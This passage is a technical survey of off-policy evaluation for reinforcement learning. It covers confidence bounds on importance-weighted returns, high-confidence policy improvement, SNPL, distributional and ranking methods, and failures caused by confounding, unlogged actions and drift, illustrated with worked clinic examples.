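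If the weight at each of ten steps can be as large as 5, their product can reach 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. The subtracted term is then about 378,000, even though returns can't exceed 1. Bringing it back down to 0.19 would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

Other inequalities use the data better. Maurer and Pontil's bound, which *Certified Safety Curation* applied to costs, depends mainly on the standard deviation of the weighted returns. If the standard deviation is 1 and weights go up to 5, the bound subtracts 0.13 instead of 0.19. However, its last term still grows with the largest weight and reaches about 84,000 over ten steps.

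*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a lower bound designed specifically for importance-weighted returns, whose few huge values make ordinary bounds wide. A simple way to limit the effect of those values is to cap them. If returns can't be negative, replacing every weighted return above a cap with the cap itself can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. But the capped average may be far too low. In the ten-choice clinic, if the new policy earns a return of 1 in every episode, a cap of 5 reduces the average from 1 to 0.065. With 1,000 episodes and Hoeffding's inequality, no cap gives a lower bound above 0.01.

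### Test the policy or keep the baseline

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a learning procedure on such floors. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as the baseline's value, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Split the log into two parts.
2. Train a candidate policy on the first part.
3. Calculate a lower bound on its value from the second part.
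4. Return the candidate if the bound is above the minimum, and otherwise keep the baseline.

The probability of returning a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ. This holds however badly the training went, because the test data was not used to choose the candidate. Thomas and colleagues tried the procedure on a 4 × 4 gridworld, the standard mountain car problem, and a digital marketing task with real data.

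"High Confidence Policy Improvement" (2015) also proposed repeating its method to make a series of improvements, but each round adds another chance of error. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound on the total failure probability over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. For ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the bound is therefore 50%. It would be about 40% if the rounds were independent, but they share training data, and Thomas left open whether the 40% bound still holds.

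### Many candidates, one log

The guarantee also fails if a user tests many candidate policies on the same data and keeps one that passes. Each extra candidate adds another chance of error, and picking the one with the highest lower bound favours policies whose bounds are too high.

Splitting the log avoids the problem but leaves fewer episodes for the test. A Bonferroni correction uses the whole log but divides δ by the number of candidates. The two compare as follows with the numbers from the Hoeffding example.

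| Procedure | Subtracted | Floor for an estimate of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Choose on half the log, test on the other half | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Best of 100, with Bonferroni | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Best of 2,949, with Bonferroni | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Splitting the logged data in half gives the higher lower bound on performance when there are more than 20 candidate policies. But a policy that looked best on the first half partly by luck will usually have a lower estimate on the second.

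In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) use the whole log for both choosing and testing, with a technique from data privacy research. They calculate a lower bound for each candidate, add random noise to the bound and to the pass mark, and shortlist a limited number of candidates that pass. They then recalculate the bounds for the shortlist at a stricter error level, without noise. They return the candidate with the best estimated result among those that still pass, or the baseline if none does.

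The noise makes the shortlist depend only weakly on any single record. For two logs D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible shortlists,

$$\Pr[\text{shortlist}(D) \in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[\text{shortlist}(D') \in E].$$

When ε is small, the shortlist can't depend much on the accidents of this particular log, so a moderate correction is enough. For an intended error level α, the stricter level is

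$$\alpha' = (\alpha - \delta)\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\epsilon^2}{2} - \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\right),$$

where δ is now a free number between 0 and α that the user picks to make α′ as large as possible. With ε = 0.1/√n and α = 10%, α′ is about 8.1%. The user still has to correct for the shortlist, but by Cho and colleagues' guideline it contains only about ten policies out of 2,949. For the same policy, the amount subtracted from the estimate is then between 52% and 72% of what a full Bonferroni correction would subtract.

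Cho and colleagues' main test used a randomised trial of text messages at a technology company. Each user had a 50% chance of each of two treatments, so the logging probabilities were known exactly. They used most of the 1.2 million records to construct the 2,949 candidate policies, leaving about 13,000 records for choosing and testing. The baseline policy gave everyone the same treatment. A new policy could not reduce user retention and could raise the cost of messages by at most 50%, with an error level of 10% for both requirements together. They ran 300 simulations at each sample size, drawing from the 13,000 records with replacement.

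With 12,000 records and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL found a policy to replace the baseline in 99.3% of simulations, compared with 34% for the best competing method. None of the policies SNPL returned broke a requirement.

SNPL's advantage depends on a weak signal and many candidates. In a synthetic test with a stronger signal and 2,500 candidates, Bonferroni replaced the baseline in 54% of simulations. Splitting the data, with a quarter used for choosing a candidate, replaced it in 51%, and SNPL in only 20%. SNPL also covers only single-step decisions, as in the first clinic example, so it avoids weights that grow over an episode.

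Cho and colleagues also tested bounds that are valid only for large samples. These bounds approve more policies, but with 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the policies returned by one splitting method broke a requirement. This share excludes simulations that kept the baseline, so it can exceed 10% even where the guarantee holds. A user who has just received a new policy may still care more about this share than about the failure rate across all simulations.

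### Quantiles and tails from the log

Reweighting can also estimate how bad a policy's worst episodes would be. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply the weights to the whole distribution of returns. Their estimate of the probability that the new policy's return G is at most ν is

$$\hat F(\nu) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \mathbb{1}[G_i \le \nu].$$

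From this curve, an evaluator can read any quantile and calculate the CVaR. Here are five logged episodes.

| Return | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Estimated probability under the new policy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The mean falls from 56 in the log to 48 for the new policy, and the median from 60 to 40. The 50%-CVaR over episodes falls from 32 to (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 40) / 0.5 = 16, so performance in the worst episodes drops much more than the mean. If the log records costs, the same weights give the mean cost, the violation rate and the CVaR of cost.

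Like one of the CVaR formulas described earlier, the paper's formula counts the full weight of the last outcome in the tail, even when only part of that weight belongs there. When the worst outcome is 10 and has a weight of 0.4, the formula gives a 20%-CVaR of 0.4 × 10 / 0.2 = 20, although every outcome in the worst 20% is 10. Large weights make this error more likely because a single episode's weight can then exceed the probability of the whole tail.

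To get guarantees, Chandak and colleagues calculate confidence limits for F at several points and join them into a band that contains the whole true curve with probability 1 − δ. The lowest mean, quantile or CVaR of any curve inside the band is then a lower bound on the true value, and all these bounds hold simultaneously.

For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the band allows at most a 15% chance of a return of 0.2 or less and at most a 40% chance of a return of 0.5 or less. In the worst case, 15% of episodes return 0, 25% return just over 0.2 and 60% return just over 0.5, so the floor for the mean is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35. The floor for the 10%-CVaR is 0 because the worst 10% of episodes all return 0. A band can therefore give a useful floor for the mean without giving one for the tail.

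The experiments used a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, a recommender system and a gridworld in which the agent sees only part of the state, with 30 trials each and δ = 0.05. The guaranteed lower bound on the mean was competitive with Thomas and colleagues' specialised bound, and the variance bounds often needed a tenth as much data as an earlier method. Bounds on the CVaR and the variance needed more data than bounds on the median. Chandak and colleagues also calculated bootstrap intervals, which were much narrower but carry no guarantee.

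More recently, *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) proposed estimating the whole distribution of returns with a neural network. It claims that this takes no more data than conventional methods need to estimate a single policy value. The claim is about the estimate's accuracy and doesn't by itself give a user a lower bound on a particular policy's performance.

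### Ranking policies instead of valuing them

A user who only needs to know which of several policies is best can try to rank them without estimating returns. Da and colleagues' POPR ranks policies by how closely they imitate an expert, and it requires neither rewards nor logging probabilities. In their tests on average performance, the candidates were versions of one policy after different amounts of training. They determined the true order from 1,000 episodes per policy. Rank correlation with that order ranges from −1 for the exact reverse to 1 for a perfect match.

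| Method | Mountain car | Acrobot | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPR | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Plain agreement with the expert's actions | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| BayesDICE, which estimates marginal weights | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | −0.38 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

Most of POPR's advantage comes from the expert data, since simply measuring agreement with the expert does nearly as well. The test also suits this approach, because policies trained for longer usually get higher returns and act more like an expert.

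For the worst-case test, Da and colleagues ran six public mountain car policies with similar means for 10,000 episodes each and ranked them by the average of the lowest 5% of returns. POPR matched this ranking better than the other methods did. But the true worst-case order differs from the order of the published means only in the top two places. Ranking the policies by their published means alone would have given a rank correlation of 0.94, so this test provides little evidence that a method can assess worst-case performance.

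Agreement with an expert also does not give a lower bound on return. Two driving policies may each differ from the expert in 5% of states, one by braking early on empty roads and the other by braking late at crossings. Their agreement scores are about the same, although braking late at crossings is more likely to cause a collision.

### How risky is an estimator's shortlist?

If trials are possible after all, a company can use the log to choose k policies and then try only those. Kiyohara and colleagues argue that the usual measures of an estimator's accuracy ignore the harm such a shortlist can do. In their first example, two estimators have the same mean squared error (11.3), the same rank correlation (0.413) and the same best policy in first place. One underrates good policies while the other overrates bad ones, so only the second puts bad policies into the top three. They propose the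 measure

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best@}k - V(\mu)}{\text{std@}k},$$

where best@k is the true value of the best policy on the shortlist, V(μ) is the value of the behaviour policy and std@k is the standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist. The idea comes from finance, where the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's gain by its volatility.

One study compared five estimators on seven simulated control tasks, with ten candidate policies, 10,000 logged trajectories and ten seeds per task. The best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, by mean squared error in 42, and by regret in 59. Regret measures how far the chosen policy falls short of the best candidate. On mountain car, marginal importance sampling scored best on both mean squared error and regret, but its shortlists were the worst once they contained more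 than three policies.

These disagreements show that the choice of measure matters, but not that the new measure is right. The standard deviation penalises any spread, including spread among good policies. If the behaviour policy has a value of 50, a shortlist with values of 60, 61 and 62 scores 14.7, while one with values of 60, 75 and 90 scores only 3.3. Yet each policy in the second list is at least as good as its counterpart in the first, and every policy in both lists beats the behaviour policy.

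Another example from Kiyohara and colleagues compares a conservative estimator with one that picks policies at random. The conservative estimator scores higher on the ratio when the behaviour policy is weak, but random picking scores higher when the behaviour policy is strong, because random picking has a better chance of finding a better policy. This is a safety concern, since random picks are most likely to do worse than current practice when the behaviour policy is strong.

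*SCOPE-RL* (2023), a software library that includes the ratio, also has simpler measures that suit a safety claim better. One is the value of the worst policy on the shortlist. Another is the share of shortlisted policies that fall below a set requirement, such as the behaviour policy's value. The library can apply them to a policy's CVaR instead of its mean. Like the ratio, they require the policies' true values. Researchers can therefore use them to compare estimators in a simulator, but a hospital can't calculate them for its own candidate policies.

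### When the assumptions fail

All the importance-sampling guarantees above depend on conditions that real logs often don't meet.

Nobody records the probability with which a physician chose a treatment, so the evaluator has to estimate it. If the true probability is 0.20 and the estimate is 0.25, the importance weight for that action is 20% too low. After ten such actions, the product of the weights is too low by a factor of about nine.

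**Hidden causes.** Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the records don't say which. Surgeons operate on 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, and the rest get medication. Medication cures 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, while surgery cures 40% and 90%. Giving everyone medication would cure 50% of patients, fewer than the 59.5% the hospital cures now. But in the log, 74% of patients on medication recover, because most of them were only mildly ill. An evaluator who sees that half of all patients got medication gives each medicated patient a weight of 2 and estimates the policy's value at 0.74. More data would only narrow the interval around this wrong number. If the log contained each patient's probability of getting medication, the weights would be 10 for severe cases and 1.11 for mild ones, and the estimate would be the correct 0.50. Chandak and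 colleagues prove that recorded probabilities solve this problem in general, so they are worth storing in any automated system.

**Missing actions.** If the behaviour policy never takes an action, reweighting the log can't account for it, and episodes with that action contribute nothing to the estimate. For returns that can't be negative, this makes the estimate too low, which is a conservative error, but underestimating costs can make a dangerous policy look safe. Suppose a new policy takes an unlogged action in 30% of episodes, at a cost of 100, and has a cost of 5 in the others. Its expected cost is 33.5, but the estimate from the log would be about 3.5, well within a limit of 10. A warning sign is that the weights would average about 0.7 instead of 1.

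**Change over time.** Chandak and colleagues tested a recommender system in which users' interests drifted over 1,000 logged episodes. Bounds that ignored the drift failed to contain the true return distribution for the next episode. Modelling the trend made the bounds more accurate but wider. For an abrupt change, such as a new group of patients, Chandak and colleagues widen the bounds by the largest shift, ε, that the user thinks possible. With ε = 0.05, the worst 5% of episodes could all have the lowest possible return, so no amount of old data can give a useful lower bound on the 5%-CVaR.

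### Cautious bounds or sharper estimates

The case against guaranteed bounds is that they lead users to reject nearly every new policy. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that they need too much data for fields such as robotics, and favours approximate bootstrap bounds. In the SPIBB gridworld experiments, high-confidence policy improvement did best at a setting that corresponds to only 10% confidence. Rejecting a new policy also carries a risk, because the organisation then keeps a baseline that may itself be harming people.

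The bootstrap is least reliable where the log has the least data. In the ten-choice clinic, suppose that getting drug B eight or more times causes a reaction with a cost of 100, and that there are no other costs. The new policy's expected cost is 68. But 92.5% of logs with 1,000 patients contain nobody who got B that often. The estimated cost is then 0, and so are both ends of the bootstrap interval, because resampling can't produce an episode that the log lacks. Hoeffding's inequality gives a ceiling of about 4 million, which is correct but useless, since the cost can't exceed 100.

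A sharper estimate is usually good enough for choosing which policies to try first under supervision, because the trial can still expose a mistake. The case for a guaranteed bound is much stronger when there is no trial, because nothing would catch an error like the one in the clinic before patients had the reaction.

Guarantees are far easier to get for small policy changes. If the clinic's new policy raised the share of drug B from 20% to 30% rather than to 80%, the largest weight over ten choices would be 58 instead of a million. With 10,000 episodes and returns close to 1, Maurer and Pontil's bound would subtract only about 0.07 from the estimate. The clinic could then collect new data under the approved policy and make another small change, but the permitted failure probabilities would add up over the rounds.
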